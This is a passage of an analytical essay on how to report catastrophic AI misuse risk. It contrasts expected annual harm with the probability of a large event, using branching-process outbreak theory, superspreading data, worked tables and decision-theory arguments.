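# Expected harm and the chance of a large event: what outbreak theory implies for reporting catastrophic AI misuse risk

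## Mean harm and the chance of a large event

Catastrophic AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm on a very large scale. The most commonly discussed cases are biological weapons and cyberattacks. Several research groups have begun to estimate the risk, because AI companies and regulators need a way to decide how much risk is too much. Many of these estimates are averages, expressed as expected deaths or dollars of damage per year.

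In epidemiology, the chance that an infection takes off in a population is separate from the expected number of cases, and two diseases can have the same value for one but very different values for the other. Epidemiologists usually model outbreaks as branching processes, in which each case independently produces a random number of new cases. *Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages* (2012), for instance, treats the chance that an outbreak never stops separately from the average size of the outbreaks that do stop. This distinction may be a reason not to report catastrophic AI misuse risk as a single average.

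### What the average is an average of

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses "misuse" for cases in which an AI system helps a human actor cause harm. The term excludes accidents and cases in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. *Severity* is the size of the harm from one incident, in deaths or money. *Mean severity* is the average harm per incident, so it depends on whether failed attempts count as incidents.

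The mean number of deaths per attack, for the same set of terrorist attacks, depends heavily on whether attacks that kill no one are included. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a database in which only 25% of terrorist attacks in Europe, and 11% of those in the United States, cause any deaths. The mean per attack is therefore a quarter of the mean per deadly attack in Europe, and about a ninth in the United States.

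The choice of denominator can reverse the apparent direction of a trend. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, and one succeeds and kills 100 people. Mean severity is 10 deaths per attempt, or 100 per successful attack. Now suppose AI leads people to make 90 more attempts a year, of which one succeeds and also kills 100. Mean severity falls to 2 deaths per attempt and stays at 100 per successful attack, even though the yearly death toll doubles.

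Dividing by years instead of incidents avoids that particular trap, and gives *expected harm*: the probability-weighted average of total harm over a period. Its unit is deaths per year or, in the engineering version that TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* sets out, euros per year. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues calculate it for each route to harm as

$$E[H] = N \times P_{\text{success}} \times h$$

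where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_{\text{success}}$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the mean harm per success. Failed attempts count in $N$, and the success probability then discounts them. In the example above the formula gives 10 × 0.1 × 100 = 100 deaths a year before AI and 100 × 0.02 × 100 = 200 after it. The difference of 100 is the *uplift*, the increase in risk due to AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break $N$ down further, into the number of attackers and the attempts that each one makes, and express the result as expected annual economic damage.

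Some surveys use "severity" in another sense, to mean a score on a scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), where a 5 meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage. A mean score can't be converted into a mean number of deaths, because a mean of 3 could come from confidence that the harm would rate a 3 or from an even split between 1 and 5. The study separately reported the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years, which the experts put at 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks.

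That last figure is close to the *chance of a large event*, which is the probability that at least one incident in a period exceeds a stated size. This probability means little without the size and the period, and it also matters whether the size applies to one incident or to a whole year. Anterola and colleagues, for example, compare their annual totals with a billion-dollar trigger in Californian law that applies to a single incident. They use the trigger as an order-of-magnitude reference and warn that an annual total above it does not by itself meet the legal threshold.

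A percentage beside a sum of money can also express confidence about an average. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample claim in which a given test score might make an analyst 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The chance that damage exceeds $1 billion in a particular year could be much lower than 90% if the average comes from rare, enormous losses.

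### Two profiles with the same mean

Two invented risk profiles have the same mean harm, 1,000 deaths a year, but very different chances of a large event. In profile A, AI misuse causes 1,000 incidents every year, and each kills one person. In profile B, each year carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of one incident that kills a million people, and there are no other incidents.

| | Profile A | Profile B |
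|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean deaths per incident | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Deaths in a typical year | 1,000 | 0 |
| Yearly chance of an incident that kills 10,000 or more | 0 | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one such incident in 50 years | 0 | about 4.9% |

Under profile A, one year of records would be enough to check the estimate of 1,000 deaths. Under profile B, there would be about a 95% chance of seeing no deaths in fifty years. The estimate would be correct throughout, but it would look far too high before a large event and far too low in the year one happened.

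Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates an improbable scenario that does great damage with a probable one that does little, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". They proposed that an analyst list the possible scenarios with a probability and a consequence for each, order them by damage, and add up the probabilities starting from the worst. This produces a curve that shows, for each size of harm, the probability of harm at least that large. Such a graph is called an *exceedance curve*, and its vertical axis can show either a yearly probability or a yearly frequency. Kaplan and Garrick treat the whole curve as the risk and the mean as only a summary of it.

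On such a graph, with frequency on the vertical axis, profile A is a tall, thin block representing 1,000 incidents a year that each kill one person. Profile B is a long, flat block, with a frequency of 0.001 a year at every size up to a million deaths. Both blocks have an area of 1,000 deaths a year, which is the expected harm. The chance of a large event depends on the height of the curve at the size chosen as large, and that height can differ between curves with the same area.

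Someone who cares only about the long-run number of deaths, and not whether they occur in the same event, can agree that A and B differ and still consider them equally bad. The difference therefore doesn't determine which figure to publish.

### Splitting the mean at a threshold

A simple identity connects the two figures. Let $X$ be the total harm in a year and $t$ any threshold. Then

$$E[X] = P(X \ge t)\,E[X \mid X \ge t] \;+\; P(X < t)\,E[X \mid X < t].$$

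The mean equals the chance of reaching the threshold times the mean size of events that reach it, plus the chance of staying below the threshold times the mean size of events below it. With a threshold of 10,000 deaths, profile B has a mean of 0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 1,000 deaths. Profile A has no chance of reaching the threshold, so its mean is 0 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 deaths.

Because $X$ is a yearly total, exceeding a low threshold does not mean that a large incident occurred. In Profile A, $X$ exceeds 500 deaths every year, although no incident kills more than one person. Expected harm can instead be split by the size of single incidents, using the expected number of incidents per year on each side of the threshold in place of the two probabilities, and the mean harm per incident in place of the two conditional means. This changes almost nothing for rare incidents, since an expected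 number of 0.001 a year is practically the same as a yearly chance of 0.1%. It matters for frequent incidents, because an expected number such as 1,000 a year cannot be treated as a probability.

Risk analysts have worked with the parts of this identity for decades. Mitsiopoulos and Haimes (1989), in *Generalized Quantification of Risk Associated with Extreme Events*, described a method for dividing outcomes into three ranges, from frequent and small to rare and large, and calculating a separate mean for each. Frohwein and Lambert (2000), in *Risk of Extreme Events in Multiobjective Decision Trees Part 1. Severe Events*, studied the expected outcome given that the outcome exceeds a threshold the decision-maker chose beforehand. This is the "mean size above" in the formula. Haimes (1992), in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value*, argued that relying on the expected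 value alone can give fallacious results because it treats catastrophes and trivial events alike.

"Fallacy" is a strong word for it, because the identity shows that a correctly calculated mean includes every outcome at its proper weight, including the million deaths in profile B. But a reader can't tell from the mean alone how likely an event of that size is. An expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year could reflect a 0.1% chance of a year with a million deaths, a 1% chance of a year with 100,000, or a 2% chance of a year with 25,000 on top of a steady 500 deaths a year from small incidents.

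If the mean is 1,000 deaths a year, the yearly chance of 10,000 or more deaths can be at most 10%, because with a higher chance those years alone would push the mean past 1,000. (This is Markov's inequality, $P(X \ge t) \le E[X]/t$.) A reader who knows only the mean therefore knows only that the chance is between zero and 10%. It is just as hard to infer the mean from the chance. A 0.1% yearly chance of at least 10,000 deaths contributes 10 expected deaths a year if such events kill 10,000 people, and 1,000 if they kill a million.

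Righetti's bioterrorism estimates have roughly the shape of profile B. They concern lone attackers who release an engineered virus, and they count an epidemic as having taken off once it kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti estimates that if AI systems gave novices substantial help with both laboratory work and attack planning, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti calls this "equivalent" to 12,000 additional expected deaths per year. The equivalence depends on how many people an epidemic would kill once it had taken off. Righetti assumes about 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Most of the sources behind that assumption imply averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. A good part of the mean therefore comes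 from these largest epidemics, which a reader could not tell from the mean alone.

The cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues looks more like profile A. Their illustrative total for a highly capable model open to the public is about $68 billion of additional harm a year. About 73% of it comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, in many small incidents, each far smaller than a catastrophe. They say that the inputs are their own rough settings and that small incidents dominate because of a modelling choice. The estimate shows what such a total can contain, but it is weak evidence about what AI-enabled cybercrime is like.

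### The comparison with outbreaks, and three views of it

Nobody appears to have explicitly used the epidemic comparison to argue for a way of reporting AI risk. The nearest work uses the mathematics for other purposes. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies branching processes to AI agents that create further agents, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models failures that spread through fleets of AI agents in finance. *Dark Speculation* (2025) covers the distribution of losses from frontier AI, but takes its model from insurance. Bates writes in *Dissolving AI Risk* that "means are misleading", but is objecting to averaging very different guesses at the probability of catastrophe, not incidents of different sizes. Righetti treats take-off and death toll separately but draws no general lesson from this. Applying outbreak theory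 to the reporting of misuse risk is therefore an inference that no established literature supports.

One view is that analysts should report expected harm, as Anterola and colleagues do for misuse, because it puts different risks in a common unit and lets people add them up. A second is that they should report the chance of a large event, or the chances of large events of several sizes. This is closer to what regulators in other industries do when the harm is loss of life, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A third is that outbreak theory is a poor guide to AI misuse whichever figure analysts report, because attackers choose their targets and learn from failure, and one attack does not ordinarily cause the next as one infection causes another.

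## How outbreak theory separates the chance of take-off from expected size

A branching process begins with one infected person, and each case independently infects a random number of others. The model grew out of Francis Galton's nineteenth-century work on why surnames die out, which counted sons instead of infections. Epidemiologists use it for the early stage of an outbreak, when nearly everyone an infected person meets can still catch the disease.

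The main input is the *offspring distribution*, which gives the probabilities $p_0, p_1, p_2, \ldots$ that one case produces 0, 1, 2 or more new cases. Its average is the reproduction number, $R$:

$$R = p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + \cdots$$

The people the first case infects are generation 1, the people they infect are generation 2, and so on. Each case produces $R$ new cases on average, so each generation is on average $R$ times as large as the one before, and the mean number of cases in generation $n$ is $R^n$. This formula uses only the average of the offspring distribution, so two diseases with the same $R$ have the same mean number of cases in every generation, even if in one nearly everybody infects one or two people and in the other most people infect nobody and a few infect dozens.

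### The chance of extinction

The chance that an outbreak dies out depends on the whole offspring distribution. Call this chance $q$ for an outbreak that starts from one case. Southall, Ogi-Gittins and colleagues (2023), in *A practical guide to mathematical methods for estimating infectious disease outbreak risks*, derive it from the number of people the first case infects. With probability $p_0$ that number is zero, and the outbreak is over. If the first case infects two people, the outbreak dies out only if both of their chains of infection die out, which has probability $q^2$ because the chains are independent. The same reasoning gives $q^3$ for three people, and so on. Adding up all the possibilities gives

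$$q = p_0 + p_1 q + p_2 q^2 + p_3 q^3 + \cdots = g(q).$$

The function $g$ is the *probability generating function* of the offspring distribution. It combines all the probabilities in one formula, and its slope at $q = 1$ is $R$.

The equation $g(q) = q$ always has the solution $q = 1$, because the probabilities add up to 1. If it also has a smaller solution, the smaller one is the chance of extinction. To see why, let $q_n$ be the chance that the outbreak has ended by generation $n$. The outbreak starts with one case, so $q_0 = 0$. By the same reasoning as before, $q_{n+1} = g(q_n)$. Since $g$ is an increasing function, $q_n$ rises from one generation to the next but can't pass a solution, so it settles at the smallest one.

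A smaller solution exists only if $R$ is above 1, with one trivial exception. The graph of $g$ bends upwards and reaches the point (1, 1) with slope $R$. If $R$ is 1 or less, the curve stays above the diagonal until that point, so the only solution is 1 and extinction is certain. The exception is a disease in which every case infects exactly one person, which continues forever with one case per generation. If $R$ is above 1, the curve approaches (1, 1) from below the diagonal, so it must cross the diagonal earlier. Oz, Rubinstein and Safra (2020), in *Superspreaders and High Variance Infectious Diseases*, prove that there is exactly one such crossing. The chance of take-off is then $1 - q$.

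For $R$ below 1, there is also a shorter proof that the outbreak dies out with probability 1. The probability that generation $n$ contains any cases is at most the mean number of cases in it, $R^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

If $m$ infected people arrive separately, the outbreak fails only if all $m$ chains of transmission die out, so the chance of take-off is $1 - q^m$. Southall and colleagues point out that the arrivals needn't be simultaneous, as long as the conditions for transmission stay the same. The virus that causes COVID-19 entered the United Kingdom more than 1,000 times between January and June 2020, and only some of those arrivals led to sustained transmission.

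### Three diseases with R = 1.5

Epidemiologists usually describe uneven spread with a *negative binomial* offspring distribution, which has two parameters, the mean $R$ and the dispersion parameter $k$. In this model each person has their own expected number of infections, which varies from person to person around $R$, and the actual number then varies by chance around that expectation. Its generating function is

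$$g(s) = \left(1 + \frac{R}{k}(1 - s)\right)^{-k}$$

and its variance is $R + R^2/k$. A small $k$ means that a few people cause most infections. When $k$ is very large, everyone has the same expected number, and the distribution becomes a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put $k$ at about 0.1 for COVID-19 early in the pandemic, which implies that around 10% of cases caused 80% of transmission.

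The case $k = 1$ comes from the most common epidemic model, in which people pass from susceptible to infectious to removed (recovered or dead). If an infectious person infects others at a constant rate and stops being infectious at a constant rate, then at each step there is a fixed probability that the next event is another infection. Southall and colleagues show that the extinction equation then becomes

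$$Rq^2 - (R+1)q + 1 = 0,$$

which has the solutions 1 and $1/R$. The chance of take-off is therefore $1 - 1/R$, or one in three when $R$ is 1.5. For other values of $k$ the equation usually needs a computer.

The table gives illustrative calculations for three diseases, all with $R = 1.5$.

| | Even spread (Poisson) | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first case infects nobody | 22% | 40% | 76% |
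| Chance of take-off from one case | 58% | 33% | 7% |
| Chance of take-off from ten separate cases | over 99.9% | 98% | 50% |
| Mean cases in generation 10, all outbreaks | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Mean cases in generation 10, outbreaks still going | 99 | 171 | 827 |

The chance of take-off from one case is more than eight times as high with even spread as with $k = 0.1$, yet the mean number of cases in generation 10 is $1.5^{10} = 57.7$ either way. The means agree because the outbreaks that survive are much larger with $k = 0.1$. An outbreak with $k = 0.1$ usually survives its first few generations only if someone infects a lot of people, so the survivors have many cases early on. *Finite-time scaling for epidemic processes with power-law superspreading events* (Falcó and Corral, 2021) expresses the overall mean as the chance of survival times the mean size of the surviving outbreaks. With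 $k = 0.1$, about 7% of outbreaks still have cases in generation 10, and they average 827 cases in that generation, which gives an overall mean of about 58.

Falcó and Corral call the overall mean "not highly informative" because it includes all the extinct outbreaks as zeros. This criticism is fair for an outbreak in progress, since the outbreaks people can observe at a given time are the ones that have survived. But before the first case arrives, the zeros are possible outcomes and belong in the average.

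Oz and colleagues give an approximate formula that makes the role of the variance, $V$, easier to see:

$$1 - q \approx \frac{2(R-1)}{R^2 + V - R}.$$

The chance of take-off rises as $R$ increases above 1 and falls as the variance grows. For the three diseases in the table, the formula gives 44%, 22% and 4%. All three are too low, as its estimates were for every distribution Oz and colleagues tried, but the approximation improves as $R$ gets closer to 1.

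At a given $R$, the chance of take-off depends on how much the infectious period varies between people, as well as on superspreading. Southall and colleagues reduce this variation by having people pass through several infectious stages instead of one, which has the same effect as raising $k$ from 1 to the number of stages. With $R = 2$, the chance of take-off is 50% with one stage and 62% with two, and it approaches 80% as the infectious period becomes the same length for everyone.

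The chance of take-off can also depend on who brings the infection in. In another of their examples, children mix mostly with children and adults have fewer contacts. Their equations give a chance of take-off of about 42% if the first case is a child and 26% if it is an adult, even though the disease, the population and $R$ are the same in both cases.

### Final size in a population of a million

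The branching process assumes an endless supply of people to infect. In a real population, the number of people left to infect falls as the disease spreads, and a major outbreak eventually stops. The total number of people it has infected is its *final size*. Suppose the three diseases above each enter a population of one million, where people differ in how infectious they are but not in how easily they catch the disease.

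The final size follows from a short calculation. If a fraction $z$ of the population eventually catches the disease, and each of those people makes $R$ potentially infectious contacts on average, then each member of the population receives $Rz$ such contacts on average. The chance of receiving none is $e^{-Rz}$, so

$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz}.$$

With $R = 1.5$ the solution is 58%, or about 583,000 people. The dispersion parameter doesn't appear in the equation because differences in infectiousness average out once thousands of people are infectious. *Distribution of outbreak sizes for SIR disease in finite populations* (2019) states the general result that, in a large population of equally susceptible people, variation in infectiousness affects the probability of an epidemic but not its final size.

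The chance of take-off with even spread was also 58%, because both numbers come from the same equation. *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) explains the match for contact networks where infection can travel equally well in both directions. A person who could start a large epidemic is also a person whom a large epidemic could reach, so the two fractions are equal. With uneven infectiousness they can differ, since someone who never infects anyone can still catch the disease.

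The expected final size is very nearly the chance of take-off times 583,000, because outbreaks that die out early add very little. It is about 340,000 people with even spread, 194,000 with $k = 1$ and 39,000 with $k = 0.1$. The three diseases therefore differ in expected final size, even though their mean number of cases in an early generation is the same. In generation 10, the surviving outbreaks under $k = 0.1$ are about eight times as large as those under even spread, which exactly offsets their rarity. But that lead equals only about five generations of growth, and all the surviving outbreaks then reach the same limit, so the rarer ones end up no larger than the others.

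In the comparison with AI misuse, expected harm corresponds most closely to expected final size, since both are averages of a total. Whether AI-enabled harms reproduce at all is a separate question. If the chance of take-off fell from 58% to 7% and the size of a major outbreak stayed the same, expected final size would fall in the same proportion, so an analyst who calculated expected harm correctly would not miss the change.

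Differences in how easily people catch the disease, by contrast, mainly change the final size, not the chance of take-off. *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population* reports that an epidemic is most likely when everyone is equally infectious, and that it infects the most people when everyone is equally susceptible. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) also finds that, for a given mean susceptibility, the final size is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. Unequal susceptibility makes it smaller because the most susceptible people catch the disease early, and those who remain are harder to infect. The ordering can reverse if the comparison holds a quantity other than the mean fixed.

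### Large averages without take-off

For $R$ below 1, the mean total number of cases, including the first, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

The mean outbreak size is 10 cases at $R = 0.9$ and 100 cases at $R = 0.99$, but the chance of take-off is zero for both diseases.

A large outbreak is possible even when the chance of take-off is zero. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that one introduction leads to more than 1,000 cases is about 1 in 100,000 at $R = 0.9$ and about 1.7% at $R = 0.99$. At $R = 0.99$, 37% of outbreaks consist of the first case alone, and the mean of 100 cases comes largely from a few long chains of transmission. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that uneven transmission can also produce large outbreaks when the reproduction number is below 1. The chance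 of take-off and the chance of exceeding a stated size are therefore different quantities, although they are nearly equal when $R$ is well above 1 and the stated size lies between those of the small outbreaks and the major ones.

At $R = 1$ extinction is certain unless every case infects exactly one other, yet the mean total number of cases is infinite, because the mean is 1 in each of infinitely many generations. With $k = 1$, the chance that the outbreak is still going in generation $n$ is $1/(n+1)$, and outbreaks that are still going have an average of $n+1$ cases in that generation, which keeps the overall mean at 1. In generation 99, for example, there is a 1% chance that any cases remain, and a mean of 100 cases if they do.

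As $R$ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the mean total goes from 100 to infinity, while the chance of take-off with $k = 1$ rises only from zero to about 1%. The mean is finite for any actual disease because the size of the population limits the total. But the expected size can still change greatly over a range of $R$ in which take-off remains unlikely.

### Superspreading in recorded outbreaks

*Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues, 2005) made $k$ a standard part of the subject. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues used contact-tracing records from eight diseases that spread directly from person to person, and counted how many people each known case had infected. One data set covers 34 cases of SARS in Beijing in 2003. If spread were even, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution. For several diseases, more cases had infected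 nobody, and more had infected a large number, than a Poisson distribution predicts, so the researchers fitted the negative binomial distribution instead.

Their estimate of $k$ was 0.16 for SARS in Singapore (90% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.64) and 0.37 for smallpox in Europe (0.26 to 0.69). With an $R$ of 1.63, the SARS estimate implies about a 12% chance of take-off from one case, compared with 66% under a Poisson distribution with the same $R$. *Bounding the Size and Probability of Epidemics on Networks* (2008) likewise finds that the distribution of infectiousness in SARS is consistent with a low probability of an epidemic.

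Boudreau and colleagues put these estimates in a table with more recent ones and used the confidence limits on $R$ and $k$ to calculate a range for the chance of take-off. The last column below is $R^{10}$, which shows what happens to the average in the model. It is not a forecast, because it ignores the limited population and any response to the outbreak.

| Outbreak | R | k | Chance of take-off from one case | Mean cases in generation 10 |
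|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, Italy, 2009 | 1.32 | 8.09 | 37–42% | 16 |
| SARS, Singapore, 2003 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 0–46% | 132 |
| Mpox, UK, 2022–23 | 1.82 | 0.30 | 13–35% | 399 |
| SARS-CoV-2, China, 2020 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 6–21% | 9,500 |
| Smallpox, Europe, 1958–73 | 3.19 | 0.37 | 21–59% | 109,000 |

The influenza and SARS-CoV-2 rows are the clearest real example of the two measures giving opposite rankings. The mean for SARS-CoV-2 in generation 10 is almost 600 times that for the influenza strain, but a single case of the influenza strain was at least 1.7 times as likely to start an epidemic, even at the ends of the ranges most favourable to SARS-CoV-2. The ranking by chance matters less when there are many imported cases, because the chance of an epidemic then approaches 100% for both.

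These values of $k$ are less certain than they look, because contact tracers often can't tell whether a person at the end of a recorded chain infected nobody or infected people the tracers never found. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* tested how much this matters by leaving such cases out. Estimates of $k$ rose about tenfold, the median for SARS became 0.87, and Ebola and influenza no longer appeared to spread unevenly. Leaving out every such case surely overcorrects, since many people do infect nobody. Still, a change in $k$ from 0.16 to 0.87 would by itself raise the chance of take-off for SARS from 12% to 36%.

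The chance of take-off also depends on the shape of the distribution. With a small $k$, the negative binomial implies that many people have almost no capacity to infect others. Zhao, Chong and colleagues (2022) consider this unrealistic in *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease*. They split infectiousness into a part that everyone shares and a part that varies, and this model fits some COVID-19 and SARS data better. If everyone shares 30% of the average infectiousness in the disease with $R = 1.5$ and $k = 0.1$, and the other 70% varies with the same $k$, the chance of take-off rises from 7% to about 15%, while the mean number of cases in each generation stays the same.

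### Three ways to halve R

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues also compared two kinds of control measure. A population-wide measure, such as general mask-wearing, makes everyone somewhat less infectious. An individual measure, such as isolation, stops some people from infecting anyone and leaves the rest as they were. The researchers found that, for the same reduction in $R$, an outbreak is more likely to die out under individual measures than under population-wide ones.

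A worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a disease spreads evenly with $R = 3$, which gives a 94% chance of take-off. Halving everyone's infectiousness brings $R$ down to 1.5 and the chance of take-off to 58%. Completely isolating a random half of cases also brings $R$ down to 1.5. Now, however, half of all cases infect nobody and the other half still infect three people on average, so the extinction equation becomes

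$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-3(1-q)}$$

and the chance of take-off is 29%. Isolation leaves exactly half the chance that the population-wide measure leaves. The same is true for uneven spread, provided that the population-wide measure blocks each infection with a probability of one half. If the disease had $k = 0.1$, for example, the two chances would be about 7% and 3%.

A third way to halve $R$ is to give a random half of the population complete immunity before the disease arrives. *Bounding the Size and Probability of Epidemics on Networks* makes a similar comparison and concludes that measures with an uneven effect on infectiousness are best for preventing an epidemic, while measures with an uneven effect on susceptibility are best for limiting its size. The table applies all three measures to the disease with $R = 3$ in a population of one million, and assumes that the first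 person infected has no immunity.

| | Halve everyone's infectiousness | Isolate half of cases | Immunise half of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| R afterwards | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of take-off | 58% | 29% | 58% |
| Final size if the outbreak takes off | 583,000 | 583,000 | 291,000 |
| Expected final size | 340,000 | 170,000 | 170,000 |

Isolation and immunisation have the same expected final size, 170,000 people. But isolation leaves a 29% chance of an epidemic that infects 583,000, while immunisation leaves a 58% chance of an epidemic half that size. Even the expected final size hides this difference in the chance of take-off, because the two measures also change the size of a major outbreak. A health service that could cope with 300,000 infections but not 500,000 would prefer immunisation, while one that wanted the best chance of avoiding an epidemic altogether would prefer isolation.

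The advantage of individual measures depends on applying them to the right number of people in time, and on how infectiousness varies. If a substantial part of infectiousness is common to everyone, as in the model of Zhao and colleagues, measures aimed at a high-risk minority do not reduce that part. Their results favour population-wide measures as the first step against COVID-19.

### Superspreading with infinite variance

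Under a negative binomial distribution, very large superspreading events are rare enough that the variance is finite. Some researchers have argued that SARS and COVID-19 have a heavier tail, in which the probability that one case infects $j$ people falls roughly as $j^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 2 and 3. This distribution has a finite mean, so $R$ is still defined, but its variance is infinite.

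Falcó and Corral worked out the consequences for an outbreak with $R$ close to 1. The mean number of cases at any time is the same as for any other disease with that $R$, but the chance of take-off is proportional to $(R-1)^{1/(\gamma-2)}$ instead of $R-1$. If $\gamma$ is 2.5, the exponent is 2, so lowering $R$ from 1.10 to 1.05 would cut the chance of take-off to about a quarter of its previous value, compared with about half for a disease with finite variance. Since the mean is the same for both diseases at a given $R$, the outbreaks that survive must be larger under power-law superspreading. In this respect it is more dangerous, even though it makes extinction more likely.

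The contrast is sharpest at $R = 1$. With finite variance, the chance that an outbreak is still going after a time $t$ falls as $1/t$, and the average size of outbreaks that last that long grows as $t$. With $\gamma = 2.5$, the chance falls as $1/t^2$ and the average size grows as $t^2$. The expected duration of an outbreak is therefore finite with $\gamma = 2.5$ but infinite with finite variance. The expected total number of cases is infinite either way.

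Falcó and Corral accept that the evidence for power-law superspreading could be weak, and note that other distributions fit some data sets better. They also warn that the largest events alone are not enough to calculate an outbreak's chance of survival, because it depends on the whole offspring distribution, including all the people who infect one other person or nobody.

### What counts as a major outbreak

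In the branching process, a major outbreak is one that never ends, which is impossible for a real outbreak. Boudreau and colleagues list the assumptions behind this definition, which are that the population is infinite, people do not change their behaviour in response to the disease, and the pathogen does not mutate. Epidemiologists who work with real or simulated outbreaks therefore need a cut-off for what counts as major.

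There is no standard threshold for when an outbreak has taken off. Southall and colleagues report that "epidemic" and "pandemic" have no precise definitions, and that scientists disagreed about when COVID-19 became a pandemic. Some studies count an outbreak as established once it reaches 100 infections. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have counted influenza as an epidemic once the share of deaths from pneumonia or influenza is 1.645 standard deviations above its seasonal baseline.

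The choice of cut-off often makes little difference when $R$ is well above 1. Southall and colleagues simulated 100,000 outbreaks in a population of 1,000 for each of several values of $R$. When $R$ was not close to 1, most outbreaks either ended after a few cases or infected a large part of the population. Any cut-off in the gap between these two groups would give nearly the same probability. They see a similar division in the record of Ebola outbreaks from 1976 to 2020. Most were small, but those that began in 2014 and 2018 were far larger. When $R$ is close to 1, the gap closes and the probability depends on the cut-off.

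Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020), in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, propose cut-offs based on the resources available to control the disease. They consider three definitions of a severe epidemic: many people are infected at once, many are infected in total, or the disease persists for a long time. For the same outbreak, the chance of a severe epidemic can differ greatly between these definitions. In the standard model with $k = 1$ and $R = 1.5$, a major outbreak in a population of one million infects 583,000 people in total but only about 63,000 at its peak. The chance that more than 100,000 people catch the disease is therefore about 33%, while the chance that more than 100,000 have it at once is practically zero.

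Epidemiologists often report the chance of take-off for a stated number of introductions. Southall and colleagues describe a study from the 2014–16 Ebola epidemic in West Africa that estimated, country by country, the chance that a single undetected case would start an epidemic, and found a high chance for Nigeria. Software now makes such estimates routine. *probability_epidemic* (2025), a function in the statistical package *superspreading*, takes $R$, $k$, the number of initial cases and the strength of population-wide and individual controls, and returns the probability of a large epidemic. In its documentation's example, ten initial cases with $R = 1.5$ and $k = 0.1$ have about a 50% chance of starting one. The size of the epidemic needs a separate calculation.

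## The case for reporting expected harm

A correctly calculated mean already includes the harm from take-off, weighted by its probability. Someone can therefore accept all of branching process theory and still think the mean is the right figure to report.

### If every death counts equally

The main argument comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It needs three premises:

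1. Every death is equally bad, no matter how many other people die in the same event.
2. When outcomes are uncertain, the better option is the one with the lower probability-weighted average of harm.
3. The estimate includes every way the harm could happen, with the right probability for each.

So if two options cost the same, the one with fewer expected deaths is better. Nothing else about the distribution of deaths can change the ranking.

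Profile A (1,000 single deaths every year) and profile B (a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths) are then equally bad. Treating the catastrophe as worse can lead to more expected deaths. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. One would prevent 1,000 single deaths a year, and the other would remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 900,000 people. If the government chooses the second because it prevents a catastrophe, it saves 100 fewer lives a year in expectation.

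Equal treatment also looks reasonable from the point of view of the people at risk. If 8 billion people are equally exposed, 1,000 expected deaths a year means that each person has a 1-in-8-million chance of dying from this cause each year, whether the deaths would come one at a time or all at once.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a more general result in 1955. Suppose that a society and its members each rank risky options by an expected value, and that the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the society's measure of value must be a weighted sum of its members' measures. *Assessing risky social situations*, a paper in welfare economics, links this theorem to the utilitarian approach, in which the sum of everyone's expected utility equals the expected value of the sum. But the paper notes that welfare economists have reached no consensus on risk,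 and that the utilitarian approach has two competitors. One reason to resist the utilitarian approach is fairness, since the mean would be no higher if the 1,000 deaths fell on the same few towns every year than if everyone shared the risk.

A different problem is that a very small probability of enormous harm can dominate the total. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a guest essay on the website utilitarianism.net, describes maximising expected utility as the standard approach to risky choices and discusses what happens when an outcome of enormous value has a tiny probability. A one-in-a-million yearly chance that AI misuse kills all 8 billion people would add 8,000 expected deaths a year, far more than the 1,000 in the example above. Nobody can check whether the right probability is one in a million or one in a billion, yet the total depends on it. An analyst could cap the value of an outcome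 or ignore probabilities below some level, but the result would no longer be a simple average of deaths.

### Adding, comparing and paying for safety

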